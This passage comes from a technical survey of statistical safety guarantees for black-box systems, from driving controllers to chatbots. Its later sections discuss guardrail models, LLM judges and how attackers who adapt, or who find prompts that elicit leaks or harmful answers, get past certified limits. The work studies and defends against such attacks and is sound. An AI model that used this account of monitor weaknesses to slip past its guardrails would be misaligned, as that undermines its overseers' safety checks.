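A tester might instead estimate $L$ as the steepest slope between any two tests. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) gives a sample size of $\frac{1}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$ pairs. With confidence $1-\delta$, at most a share $\epsilon$ of new pairs from the sampling distribution are then steeper than the estimate. For $\epsilon = 0.1\%$ and 95% confidence, this is 2,996 pairs, about the same as the number of tests without a failure needed to bound a failure rate at 0.1%. Like that bound, the estimate depends on the test distribution,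 but the covering argument needs $L$ to hold for every pair.

Estimating the true constant to within a fixed error is much harder. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) gives a worst-case bound on the number of samples that is inversely proportional to the permitted error raised to the power $2d-1$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Under this bound, halving the error in ten dimensions takes $2^{19}$, or about 524,000, times as many samples.

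Even a correct constant may be of little use, because a single steep region determines it. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) notes that one pair of points can make $L$ arbitrarily large even if the function is nearly constant elsewhere, and proposes an average measure of smoothness instead. But an average requires a distribution, which the covering argument was meant to avoid. Huang and colleagues recommend deriving the limit from equations of motion with known parameter ranges, or from a learned model with a certified constant and a separate limit on its error. Both methods require knowledge that black-box tests don't provide.

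### Jumps and text

Some systems have no finite Lipschitz constant. For example, suppose a driving controller brakes only when its image classifier gives a probability above 50% that a pedestrian is present. A tiny change in brightness can then turn a gap of 3 m into a collision. In *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, the coverage guarantee does not cover a wall in a simulated world because motion changes abruptly on contact. A pass-or-fail result also jumps from 1 to 0, so the covering argument always needs a numerical margin instead.

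Text has no obvious measure of distance. One candidate is the number of words in which two prompts differ. Among the $10^{40}$ ten-word prompts from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, each has about 100,000 neighbours that differ in one word, so if each test covers only a prompt and these neighbours, covering all prompts takes at least $10^{35}$ tests. Even if each test covered every prompt that shares at least five of the tested prompt's ten words in the same positions, the tester would still need about $4\times10^{17}$ tests. It is also implausible that one test could cover such different prompts, because inserting "not" can reverse a request. Distance in meaning is no more reliable, since a model's accuracy can depend heavily on how a task is worded.

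### Scenario optimisation

Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) write in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* that without prior knowledge such as a Lipschitz constant, guarantees for a black-box system over many time steps are "generally infeasible". They offer a weaker guarantee based partly on scenario optimisation, which chooses a system's settings from random samples.

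Suppose an engineer wants the fastest driving controller that keeps its distance in every scene. Checking every scene is impossible, so the engineer draws $N$ scenes from $P$ and finds the best settings that satisfy the requirement in all of them. Let $V$ be the probability that these settings violate the requirement in a new scene from $P$. Calafiore and Campi (2005) prove in *Uncertain convex programs* that $V$ is on average at most $k/(N+1)$, where $k$ is the number of settings. Their proof assumes that the requirement is convex in the settings, so a mixture of two acceptable choices of settings is also acceptable.

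Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, replace the average with a confidence bound:

$$\Pr(V > \epsilon) \le \sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom{N}{i}\epsilon^i(1-\epsilon)^{N-i}.$$

The proof uses the fact that at most $k$ of the sampled scenes determine the solution. Removing any other scene leaves the settings unchanged, so the other scenes act like tests that the chosen settings have passed. With one setting, the right side is $(1-\epsilon)^N$, the same as for $N$ tests with no failures. With $k$ settings, it matches the Clopper–Pearson equation for $k-1$ failures, so each extra setting raises the bound as much as one more failed test would. With three settings and 3,000 scenes, the 95% bound is 0.210%.

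In Campi and Garatti's example, someone draws 1,650 random points in the plane and finds the narrowest strip that contains them all. Three numbers describe the strip: its slope, height and width. With confidence of about $1-10^{-5}$, the strip contains at least 99% of the distribution the points came from. Calafiore and Campi's earlier result would require 30 million points for the same guarantee.

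The bound holds for any $P$, provided the same $P$ generates the samples and measures the violations. Calafiore and Campi call this the distribution's "double role". In their example, one millionth of the uncertain cases require a setting of at least one million and the rest require only zero. An engineer who samples a few thousand cases will almost certainly choose zero, and that choice always fails if deployment consists of the rare cases.

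*Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (2025) adds a limit on the Wasserstein distance between the sampled data and the later data. The chosen settings can themselves change the data distribution, for instance if other drivers learn to cut in front of a cautious car. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) covers such cases with a bound that applies to samples from the distribution that a given decision produces.

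*Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems* (Blohm, 2025) extends the idea from settings to safety specifications. Testers can check a whole class of specifications with one sufficiently large sample, because with high confidence it contains a violation of every specification that the system violates with more than a chosen probability. The sample size depends on how complex the class is and not on the system, but the probability of a violation is again measured under the sampling distribution.

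### Safety for one step

Wu and colleagues consider systems with random disturbances, such as gusts of wind, and a set of safe states. They draw states uniformly from the safe set, run the system for one step from each, and record whether it stays in the set. They can then guarantee, with confidence $1-\delta$, that at least a share $1-\alpha_1$ of the safe states each have a probability of at least $1-\alpha_2$ of keeping the system in the set for that step.

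With $\alpha_1=\alpha_2=5\%$ and $\delta=10^{-6}$, the basic method needed between 15,053 and 114,253 state-disturbance pairs in nine examples with two to seven dimensions, and issued a certificate in five. With only 1,000 pairs, the guarantee drops to 80% of states and an 80% probability. Drawing ten disturbances for each of 1,000 states raises the probability to 96%.

Most of these samples are needed to fit a barrier function, a polynomial that is nonnegative on safe states, negative elsewhere, and not allowed to fall too quickly in one step. The method permits a polynomial that is zero throughout the safe set, which meets the conditions whenever no sampled step leaves the set. The method therefore issues a certificate exactly when all sampled steps stay inside, and a tester can get the same guarantee by counting exits. If 5,520 pairs produce no exit, the overall exit probability is at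 most 0.25% with the same confidence. At most 5% of states can then have an exit probability above 5%, because otherwise the overall probability would be above $0.05\times0.05=0.25\%$. Counting takes 5,520 pairs in any number of dimensions, but the polynomials have at least $2^n$ coefficients in $n$ dimensions and would need about 840 million pairs in twenty dimensions.

Wu and colleagues propose applying the guarantee again at every step. They argue that it stays valid as the system moves, because whether a state is safe doesn't depend on how often the system visits it. But $1-\alpha_1$ is a share of the safe set's volume, and a controller could steer the system into the remaining 5% and keep it there. Even if the system never enters that 5%, the risk accumulates over time, and a 95% guarantee per step ensures only a 0.6% chance of staying safe for 100 steps.

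### Guarantees about volume

Uniform sampling always gives a guarantee about the share of the input volume where the system fails. In *Verifiable Learned Behaviors via Motion Primitive Composition*, Benton, Solowjow and Akella (2023) apply the bound for tests with no failures to robot behaviours that a language model assembles from simple movements. They draw the starting conditions uniformly. If 3,000 runs all succeed, then with 95% confidence the behaviour fails in at most 0.0998% of the volume of starting conditions.

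That small volume can contain most deployment scenes. Suppose ten numbers describe a traffic scene, the tester samples each uniformly over its full range, and in 90% of deployment scenes all ten lie in the middle half of their ranges. This central region fills $0.5^{10}$, or 0.098%, of the volume. A controller that fails everywhere in this region and nowhere else has about a 5.3% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, so the volume bound just fails to rule it out, even though it fails in 90% of deployment scenes. In many dimensions, uniform tests over wide ranges rarely reach ordinary conditions, though they may look cautious.

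A volume bound becomes more informative if the tester also knows $L$. If an input has a margin of $-m$, every input less than $m/L$ away also fails. In the unit cube, with distance measured as the largest difference in any feature, these failing inputs fill a volume of at least $(m/L)^d$. A failing volume below 0.1% therefore rules out any failure with $m$ above $0.001L$ in one dimension, but only failures with $m$ above $0.5L$ in ten dimensions, which is half the largest possible change in margin across the cube.

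### Gaussian processes

Gaussian-process methods replace the fixed limit $L$ with a prior, a probability distribution over possible margin functions. The prior specifies how strongly the margins of nearby inputs are correlated. After each test, the method updates this distribution and predicts the margin at untested inputs. Its predictions are less certain for inputs farther from those tested.

*Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) fits a separate Gaussian process in each part of the input space. The algorithm classifies a part as safe if even a pessimistic estimate of its lowest margin is above zero, and as unsafe if even an optimistic estimate of its highest margin is below zero. It splits the undecided parts and tests them further. It produces a map of likely failures, an estimate of the failing volume and a probability that any failure exists. Pedrielli and colleagues assume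 only that the margin is locally continuous, and splitting the space helps the algorithm handle jumps.

The stated probabilities also depend on the prior. If the true margin has a narrow dip that is very unlikely under the prior, and no test lands in it, the algorithm can classify that part as safe with high confidence. Fitting the correlations to the test results doesn't solve this, for the same reason that tests can't confirm a Lipschitz constant. In Huang and colleagues' comparison on the simulated car, the uncertainty bands of the Gaussian-process predictions either missed true trajectories away from the data or were too wide to certify safe plans near it, depending on how the width was set.

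## Where the allowed shift comes from and how to notice that it is exceeded

Most of the guarantees so far depend on a number that the safety tests don't provide, such as the radius of a family of distributions, a limit on the density ratio or the boundary of a tested region. With 3,000 clean tests, for example, the bound is 0.42% if the chi-squared radius is 0.01 and 1.1% if it is 0.1, and the test results don't show which radius is right.

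### Estimating the shift from the test data

Cauchois and colleagues, whose robust conformal procedure needs a radius, estimate it from the calibration data. They argue that future data could shift at least as much as the existing data already vary from one group of inputs to another. Their method looks for groups in which the prediction limits fail unusually often:

1. Draw many random directions in the input space.
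2. Cut the data into slices at right angles to each direction. Among the slices that hold at least a chosen share of the data, such as a third, find the one with the lowest coverage.
3. Raise the threshold until, for 95% of the directions, even the worst slice reaches the target coverage.
4. Convert this threshold into the radius that would have produced it.

A faster version fits a linear regression to half the data to find one direction in which scores get worse, then sets the threshold on the other half. Cauchois and colleagues prove that this finds the worst direction only under strong assumptions.

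The method assumes that future shifts resemble a move into one of these slices. A slice with a third of the data can have at most three times the overall failure rate. In the snow example, snow rises from 1 in 10,000 scenes to half of them. A group of test scenes that is half snow makes up at most 0.02% of the data. On average, 3,000 tests would include fewer than one scene from such a group, so allowing smaller slices would not help.

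The experiments used new test sets for the standard image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The creators of the new sets followed the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Even so, ordinary conformal prediction covered only 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images instead of 95%, and 80% of the new ImageNet images instead of 90%. The robust thresholds raised coverage, whichever version of the method set the radius, without making the prediction sets much larger. Cauchois and colleagues find this notable because the real shift probably didn't have the structure their method assumes. The assumption therefore probably doesn't explain the success.

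These coverage figures imply a minimum size for the shift. If 5% of scores exceed a threshold in one data set and 12% do in another, the score distributions are at least 0.07 apart in total variation and about 0.10 in chi-squared divergence. For a system that fails 0.1% of tests, using these distances as radii bounds the deployment failure rate at 7.1% and 1.1%, respectively. A tester would need a larger radius if they expect deployment to differ from testing more than a carefully re-collected data set differs from the original.

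### Comparing test inputs with deployment inputs

A tester who has deployment inputs can try to measure the shift by training a classifier to distinguish them from test inputs, as in domain adaptation. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and assigns input $x$ a probability $c(x)$ of coming from deployment, then $c(x)/(1-c(x))$ estimates the density ratio. The average logarithm of this ratio over deployment inputs estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A two-sample test only checks whether the two samples differ by more than chance would explain.

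A robust guarantee needs an upper limit on the shift, but a classifier's accuracy gives only a lower limit. The best possible classifier is right with probability $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$, where TV is the total variation distance. So an accuracy of 55% on fresh inputs indicates a distance of at least 0.10, but a better classifier might reveal a much larger one.

Passing a two-sample test is weak evidence for the same reason. Suppose snow rises from 10% of test scenes to 11% of deployment scenes, and a tester compares 3,000 scenes from each. Even a test of snow frequency alone, with a 5% false-alarm rate, has about a 24% chance of detecting this change. The total variation distance is 0.01, and a shift of that size raises the worst-case bound from 0.1% to 1.1%.

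Some large shifts are impossible to detect from inputs alone. Suppose a tester draws prompts uniformly from the $10^{40}$ ten-word prompts, and the chatbot fails on one in a thousand of them, scattered without pattern. If deployment consists only of the failing prompts, the failure rate in deployment is 100%. But $10^{37}$ prompts fail, so a sample of 3,000 deployment prompts almost certainly contains no repeats and looks like a sample from the test distribution. Running the chatbot on a single deployment prompt would expose the problem.

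Two-sample tests can also raise alarms about harmless changes, such as new car colours. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives an example in which one of two classes falls from 70% of inputs to 30%, but a classifier that separates them well stays accurate. In one of the reweighting experiments by Cauchois and colleagues, a threshold built for a divergence of 0.01 kept its average coverage on a data set even though the measured divergence was 3.65.

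Unlabelled inputs are more useful for deciding what to test next. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (Haensel, Adriano and colleagues, 2020) uses driving data from a whole fleet to update the share of each class of input, then adds tests where the estimated risk has grown. It estimates the failure probability of a class with $t$ clean tests as $1/(t+2)$. For the controller with 2,700 clean tests in clear weather and 300 in snow, a rise in snow from 10% to 50% of scenes raises the overall estimate from 0.07% to 0.18%. About 740 more clean snow tests would bring it back to 0.07%. The estimate can rise before any vehicle in the fleet fails, but only if the classes capture the change in inputs.

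### Letting an authority fix the domain

A public authority can also specify where a guarantee must hold. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) notes that the EU AI Act and similar frameworks require evidence of safety before release but do not name an acceptable failure rate. It proposes that an authority first set the highest acceptable failure probability and a domain of input variations, such as glare or scratches on a camera lens. The developer then tests whether the system stays below that probability within the domain. The paper compares choosing the failure probability to setting a speed limit, which accepts some accidents in exchange for mobility.

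A domain specifies which inputs count, but not how often each one occurs. The proposed testing tool draws variations at random, so it still measures a failure rate under a chosen distribution. In an example about automatic emergency braking, Levy and Perl weight each kind of disturbance by its estimated frequency in use, so someone has to know those frequencies. If conditions leave the domain, the certificate no longer applies, and a monitor in the car should trigger a fallback manoeuvre.

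The tool, called RoMA, starts from one input that the system classifies correctly and runs the system on many random variations of it. For each variation, it records the highest confidence the system gives to any wrong answer. It then uses the Anderson–Darling test to check whether these scores follow a normal distribution and, if they don't, applies a transformation intended to make them normal. The fitted normal curve gives the probability that a wrong answer's confidence crosses a set threshold.

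The normal curve lets RoMA report much lower failure rates than counting could support. Suppose the scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a failure requires a score above 0.50. That threshold is six standard deviations above the mean, and under a normal distribution the probability of exceeding it is one in a billion. Counting would support a bound of only 0.3% after a thousand variations without a failure. A thousand scores also rarely extend much beyond three standard deviations, so the Anderson–Darling test hardly checks the tail where failures lie. A logistic distribution with the same mean and standard deviation looks similar near the centre but makes failures about 19,000 times as likely.

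Levy and Perl report that language models' scores often fail the normality test when the variations are random typing errors, even after the transformation. In two such cases, RoMA still estimated the share of harmless variations at 94.44% and 93.94%, close to the true shares of 94.61% and 93.84% found by exhaustive count. But the errors, 0.17 and 0.10 percentage points, are at least as large as a claimed failure rate of 0.1%, and the second error made the model look safer than it was.

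Levy and Perl accept that RoMA cannot certify a system when normality fails. They suggest either counting every variation, which is rarely feasible, or redefining the domain until the scores become normal, for instance by testing substitutions of words with similar meaning instead of typing errors. The resulting certificate would not cover typing errors by users.

The extension gRoMA averages the results over random inputs from one category, such as images with a pedestrian. It varies only images that the system classifies correctly, so images the system misclassifies from the start don't count as failures. It adds a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of an average. The braking example sets a target of one in a billion and reports no measurements. With 99% confidence, a margin that small would require about $2.3\times10^{18}$ images, whereas the Clopper–Pearson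 bound needs 4.6 billion tests without a failure.

### An alarm that stays valid when checked after every run

After release, operators can watch for failures directly. Ordinary confidence bounds are unsuitable for this because they are valid only when the number of runs is fixed in advance. An operator who recomputes an ordinary 95% bound after every run will eventually raise a false alarm.

Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a stated probability. Their rule compares an upper bound on the failure rate in testing with a lower bound on the failure rate in deployment. It updates the deployment bound as results arrive and raises an alarm when that bound exceeds the testing bound by more than a chosen tolerance. If each bound has an error probability of 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. If the deployment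 distribution keeps changing, the rule tracks the average failure rate in deployment so far.

A simple rule of this kind can monitor a promised failure rate of 0.1%. The operator starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 10 after each failure and by $0.99/0.999$, or about 0.991, after each pass. These factors compare how likely the result is at a failure rate of 1% and at one of 0.1%. If the true rate is 0.1%, the average factor is

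$$0.001\times 10 + 0.999\times\frac{0.99}{0.999} = 1,$$

and if the rate is lower, the average is below 1. By a theorem known as Ville's inequality, a nonnegative score that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. An operator who raises the alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long the system runs.

Two failures within the first 179 runs set off this alarm. If the controller starts work in a snowy region and fails in half of its scenes, the second failure comes after four scenes on average. But after 3,000 dry-weather runs without a failure, the score has fallen to about $1.6\times10^{-12}$, and raising it to 20 then takes 14 failures.

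Podkopaev and Ramdas describe how to avoid this delay by starting a new test at every run and raising the alarm as soon as any of the tests does. False alarms then become inevitable in the long run, and the operator controls only how often they occur. Raising the limit from 20 to 10,000 ensures that a false alarm takes at least 10,000 runs on average. Five failures within about 260 runs then trigger an alarm, however many clean runs came before.

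The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the failure rate has stayed low. If the rate doubles to 0.2%, the simple rule with one score has at most about a 20% chance of ever raising an alarm, because passes lower the score faster than failures raise it. Confidence sequences can detect smaller increases but need more runs.

The operator also has to know which runs failed. A crash is obvious, but someone has to judge a chatbot's answers. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a further problem with systems that intervene. If a car brakes and no collision follows, its log does not show whether braking was necessary. Engineers have to estimate what would have happened without braking, and their estimate depends on their model of the traffic.

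When a single failure is unacceptable, these alarms come too late, because even the simple rule needs two failures. Levy and Perl call monitoring after release "corrective". An operator can instead monitor near misses, such as gaps below one metre, but has to assume that near misses become more common before collisions do. A controller that works normally until the first snowfall and then fails outright shows no earlier rise in near misses.

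### The worst prior consistent with stated beliefs

A tester may also doubt the tests themselves, because the scenes may all have been easy or the judge may have missed failures. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced in 2011, can include such doubts in the calculation. The assessor states only a few beliefs, rather than the full prior distribution over possible failure rates that an ordinary Bayesian calculation needs. The calculation then uses the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the least confidence in the system.

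Suppose the assessor believes with probability $\theta$ that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$, and wants to claim that it is at most $b$. If the system is good, the worst prior puts its failure rate at $\varepsilon$, which makes clean tests as unlikely as possible for a good system. Otherwise it puts the rate just above $b$, which makes them as likely as possible for a bad one. After $n$ independent tests without a failure, the confidence in the claim is at least

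$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

For example, if an assessor is 75% sure that the failure rate is at most 0.01%, then after 3,000 tests without a failure they can be at least 97.8% sure that it is at most 0.1%. The 75% has to come from other evidence, such as how engineers developed the system.

### Tests that may be correlated

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the method to assessors who are unsure whether their tests are independent. Its model has a second unknown, the probability that one failure follows another. If test results are perfectly positively correlated, either every test fails or none does. A system with a failure rate of 0.1% then passes any number of tests with probability 99.9%.

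Let $\varphi$ be the assessor's probability that the tests are positively correlated. In the worst case, all of this probability belongs to a bad system at that extreme. This adds a term $\varphi(1-b)$ to the denominator and reduces the term for independent tests to $(1-\theta-\varphi)(1-b)^n$. The new term doesn't shrink as the number of tests grows. The table gives the confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, again with $\theta = 75\%$. In the last column, the assessor is 75% sure that the system never fails.

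| Clean tests | Independent | 1% doubt, rate may be 0.01% | 1% doubt, system may be perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 97.8% | 96.2% | 97.2% |
| 5,500 | 99.8% | 97.5% | 98.6% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | 78.9% | 98.7% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 0.3% | 98.7% |

In the third column, the assessor eventually loses confidence as more tests come back clean. A system that fails once in 10,000 runs should fail about ten times in 100,000, so 100,000 runs without a failure suggest the perfectly correlated system. Salako and Zhao prove that confidence falls towards zero for a range of priors, however small the belief in positive correlation. A belief in negative correlation makes almost no difference.

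*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) presents a method that needs weaker prior beliefs and also covers tests with failures. In one example, 100,000 tests run without failure, and the engineering target is one failure in 100,000 runs. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the upper limit on the failure rate at 99% confidence is 0.0047%. If the assessor assigns a 0.35% probability to the tests being positively correlated, the limit is 10%, over 2,000 times as high.

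A few failures can eventually leave the assessor more confident than a perfect record would. An isolated failure among many passes rules out perfect correlation, so later clean tests count as evidence again, though the assessor may need a great many of them. Salako and Zhao conclude that assessors with weak prior evidence should look for more before they start testing. To rule out the pessimistic explanations of a clean record, an assessor could check that the test generator can reach difficult inputs and that the judge recognises known failures.

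### When the record omits the kind of failure

Salako and Muhammad apply the same method to a safety monitor that decides whether a self-driving car may carry out a planned manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily (a false positive) or by missing a danger (a false negative). They ask what happens if the log records failures but not their type.

In their example, the assessor starts out 90% sure that the monitor fails at most about once in nine billion decisions, and requires 95% confidence in a chosen upper limit. As long as no decision fails, the missing detail makes no difference. If one failure occurs after about $9\times10^{11}$ correct decisions, an assessor who ignores the kind of failure regains 95% confidence after roughly $10^{10}$ further correct decisions. One who takes it into account needs about $10^{13}$, a thousand times as many. At ten decisions a second,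 one car would need about 32,000 years to make that many, and a fleet of 100,000 would need about four months.

The second figure also depends on a belief that each kind of failure has probability at least $10^{-15}$. If the assessor sets a minimum only for the two kinds together, no number of correct decisions restores the confidence. The worst prior can then assign zero probability to a good monitor making the kind of error that has just occurred, so a single failure rules out every good monitor.

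Ignoring the kind of failure makes the monitor look safer here than the full record would, even though it assumes less. For incomplete logs, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible split between the two kinds of failure and using the lowest result. They also restrict their results to periods between major software updates or changes in the operating environment.

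## Language models: guarantees over distributions of prompts

Guarantees are especially hard to give for prompts because text has no natural measure of distance, so testing one prompt reveals little about others. Unlike the weather a car drives in, a prompt can also become more common because of how the system responds to it. If a prompt gets a forbidden answer out of a chatbot, it spreads among people who want that answer, which shifts the deployment distribution towards the failures.

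Chance also enters twice, once when a user chooses a prompt and again when the model samples an answer. Write $e(x)$ for the probability that the answer to prompt $x$ breaks the safety rule. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the prompt's elicitation probability. The failure rate is its average over prompts:

$$p_P = \sum_x e(x)\,P(x).$$

Suppose one chatbot always fails on one prompt in a thousand and never on the others, while a second fails 0.1% of the time on every prompt. Both have a failure rate of 0.1% and about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests in a sample. A shift in the distribution of prompts can raise the first chatbot's failure rate to 100% but cannot change the second's. An attacker has to find a prompt that makes the first chatbot fail, but can send the second any prompt 3,000 times and have a 95% chance of getting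 at least one harmful answer.

Sampling several answers per prompt adds less evidence than it seems to, because a chatbot may give the same result every time it sees a prompt. If a tester draws 600 prompts and samples five answers to each, 3,000 clean answers support an upper bound on the failure rate no tighter than 0.5%. Kaur found ambiguity in the published safety results for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Anthropic tested 328 prompts with five answers each and reported harmful behaviour on four prompts. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt, but readers can't calculate the rate per answer, which matters more to users, from the published figures.

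### One prompt and all its answers

Some certificates fix the prompt, so only the answer is random. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after computing a probability for every possible next token. The possible answers to a prompt form a tree in which each branch adds a token, and the probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. Adding up the probabilities of all harmful answers would give $e(x)$ exactly, but with 100,000 possible tokens, there are $10^{640}$ possible answers of 128 tokens.

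In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) explore only part of the tree. Suppose a search finds three different harmful answers with probabilities of 2, 1 and 0.5 in a million. $e(x)$ is then at least 3.5 in a million, since the unexplored branches can only add to the total. This lower bound has no confidence level because the probabilities come from the model, not from a sample of answers. The judge counts every continuation of a harmful partial answer as harmful, so the search can stop at that partial answer and add the probability of the whole branch.

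To decide where to search, the method compares the network's internal activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers. It then extends partial answers that are fairly probable and have activations similar to those of the harmful group. If this comparison is a poor guide, the search finds fewer harmful answers and the bound is lower, but it still holds.

In four experiments with a budget of about 1,000 tokens each, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers. The Clopper–Pearson intervals therefore started at zero, with upper ends between 3.8% and 28%. The tree search gave positive lower bounds in nearly all settings, and the highest was 1.3 in a million. Someone who sent the prompt with that highest bound a million times would have at least a 70% chance of getting a harmful answer.

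A lower bound on the probability of harm can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes an upper bound as well. Suppose its search has found safe answers with a total probability of 70% and harmful ones totaling 12%. The remaining 18% is unresolved, so the probability of harm is between 12% and 30%. BEAVER always extends the most probable unfinished answer. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that extends one partial answer per run of the model can resolve all answers above a chosen probability in fewer runs. Random sampling is slower because it keeps drawing the same likely answers.

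BEAVER counts a prompt as risky if more than 10% of the model's answers to it would break the rule. It certified more prompts as risky than a sampling method with the same budget, 7.6 times as many on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text and 1.2 times as many for insecure code.

Certifying a prompt as safe is harder, because the safe answers found must account for nearly all the probability. In the toxicity test, three of the five models had at most one of 300 prompts certified safe. Even a certified prompt may produce a harmful answer one time in ten, which is a hundred times the 0.1% level. The experiments also capped answers at 16 or 32 tokens, and the number of branches grows rapidly with answer length. Both tree methods need the model's next-token probabilities, so an outside tester can apply them to models with downloadable weights but not to most commercial chatbots.

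### Distributions written by the tester

To cover many prompts, a tester can define a distribution over them and sample from it. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for this purpose. One example program starts from a graph whose nodes are questions meant to draw out harmful answers, with edges between questions of similar meaning. A random path through the graph supplies the user's side of a conversation. The tester draws many paths independently, runs the chatbot on each, and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of conversations that contain a harmful answer.

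The program makes the test distribution explicit, so other people can inspect and change it. Chaudhary and colleagues also wrote a program for driving scenes and used it to test Qwen-VL, a model that interprets images. When the scene involved a right turn in the rain, the model gave incorrect or unsafe responses at least 90% of the time. In another test, a small language model, Qwen-3 4B, had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts.

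Wadhwa and colleagues apply their tree search, BEAVER, to prompts drawn from an explicitly specified distribution. They pair each request with adversarial instructions from a large collection, draw 300 pairs at random, and count how many BEAVER certifies as risky. Prompts that BEAVER can't classify count as not risky, so the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval is still a valid lower bound on the true share of risky prompts.

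In the privacy test, a prompt was risky if the model revealed an address from leaked Enron emails more than 10% of the time. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in this distribution were risky for each of the five models. The five intervals overlapped, so the test did not show that any model leaked less than another. For insecure code, the smallest lower bound was 27%. For toxicity, the lower bounds ranged from 14% for the best model to about 90% for the worst.

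The 42% is a share of contexts, not of answers. Since each risky context produces a leak more than 10% of the time, the failure rate under this distribution is at least 4.2%. If 1% of a chatbot's prompts followed the distribution, leaks from those prompts alone would make its overall failure rate at least 0.042%. The certificate doesn't show what share of a chatbot's prompts actually follow the distribution.

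A lower bound on harm, however, also applies to an attacker who can choose prompts freely. The worst prompt is at least as bad as the average one, so if the failure rate over a distribution is at least 4.2%, some prompt in it fails at least 4.2% of the time, and the attacker can choose that prompt. An upper bound of 4.2% on the average would not limit such an attacker. Certificates over written distributions are therefore better suited to proving that a model is vulnerable than to proving that it is safe.

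### Certificates for guardrails and judges

Developers often add a guardrail, a separate model that reads each prompt or answer and decides whether to block it. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) build one by writing instructions for a general-purpose language model, and they certify a limit on the share of attacks that the guardrail misses.

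The simpler method, CPS, generates 20 candidate instructions from training data. It tests them on a separate set of labelled attacks and computes a Clopper–Pearson bound on each one's miss rate. Among the candidates whose bound meets the target, it selects the one that blocks the fewest harmless prompts. Since any of the 20 bounds could be false, each is allowed only a twentieth of the total error probability. If that total and the target miss rate are both 10%, a candidate that misses no attacks must be tested on 51 to meet the target, compared with 22 for a single candidate. For a target of 0.1%, the numbers are about 5,300 and 2,300.

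A second method, CRISP, rewrites the instructions in rounds and limits how much information from the certification data each round can use. In tests of prompt injection, where an attacker tries to hide instructions to the model in its input, CRISP produced certified instructions in all twelve settings and CPS in eight. All certified guardrails stayed within their targets of 10%, 20% or 30% on held-out data. Those data came from a random split of the same dataset, so the result supports the calculation but doesn't test whether the guardrails would stay within their targets if the attacks changed.

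Jawad and colleagues warn that the certificate may no longer hold if the kinds of attack, the users or the model behind the guardrail change. The guarantee also doesn't cover attackers who adapt. In a separate check, they allowed up to 100 attempts at each attack. A guardrail certified at 10% still missed no more than 7% of attacks, while two sets of instructions optimised without a safety limit missed about 80%. In the ordinary test, the certified guardrail also blocked 42% of harmless inputs.

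In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) certify a judge on the same examples used to train it, so they don't have to set aside any labelled attacks, which are scarce. An ordinary confidence bound would be invalid because a model usually does better on its training data than on new data. PAC-Bayes theory corrects for this with a penalty that depends on how complex the trained model is.

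A simplified version shows how the penalty works. Suppose a computer file of $k$ bits describes everything that training changed in the judge. Give each possible file an error probability of $\beta\,2^{-k}$. With a suitable code for the files, these probabilities add up to at most $\beta$, so all the bounds hold together with confidence $1-\beta$. If the trained judge makes no mistakes on $n$ examples, its error rate on new ones is at most about

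$$\frac{k\ln 2+\ln(1/\beta)}{n}.$$

With 3,000 examples and 95% confidence, a judge fixed beforehand has $k=0$ and a bound of 0.1%. If training changed the judge by 80 bits, the bound is about 1.9%. Lamb and colleagues use a tighter formula that allows for mistakes, and they compress the changes to a judge with eight billion parameters to as few as 80 bits. On their largest dataset, LoRA, a standard way of adapting a language model, needed between 0.8 million and 28 million bits, too many for a useful guarantee even with about 300,000 examples. For the most compressed judges, the upper bounds on the error rate were 17% to 23% on the same dataset.

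This guarantee holds only if the chatbot's weights, its method of choosing words, its instructions and the distribution of prompts all "remain unchanged between certification and deployment". A developer who certifies a judge on the current chatbot's answers therefore has to certify the judge again for the next version.

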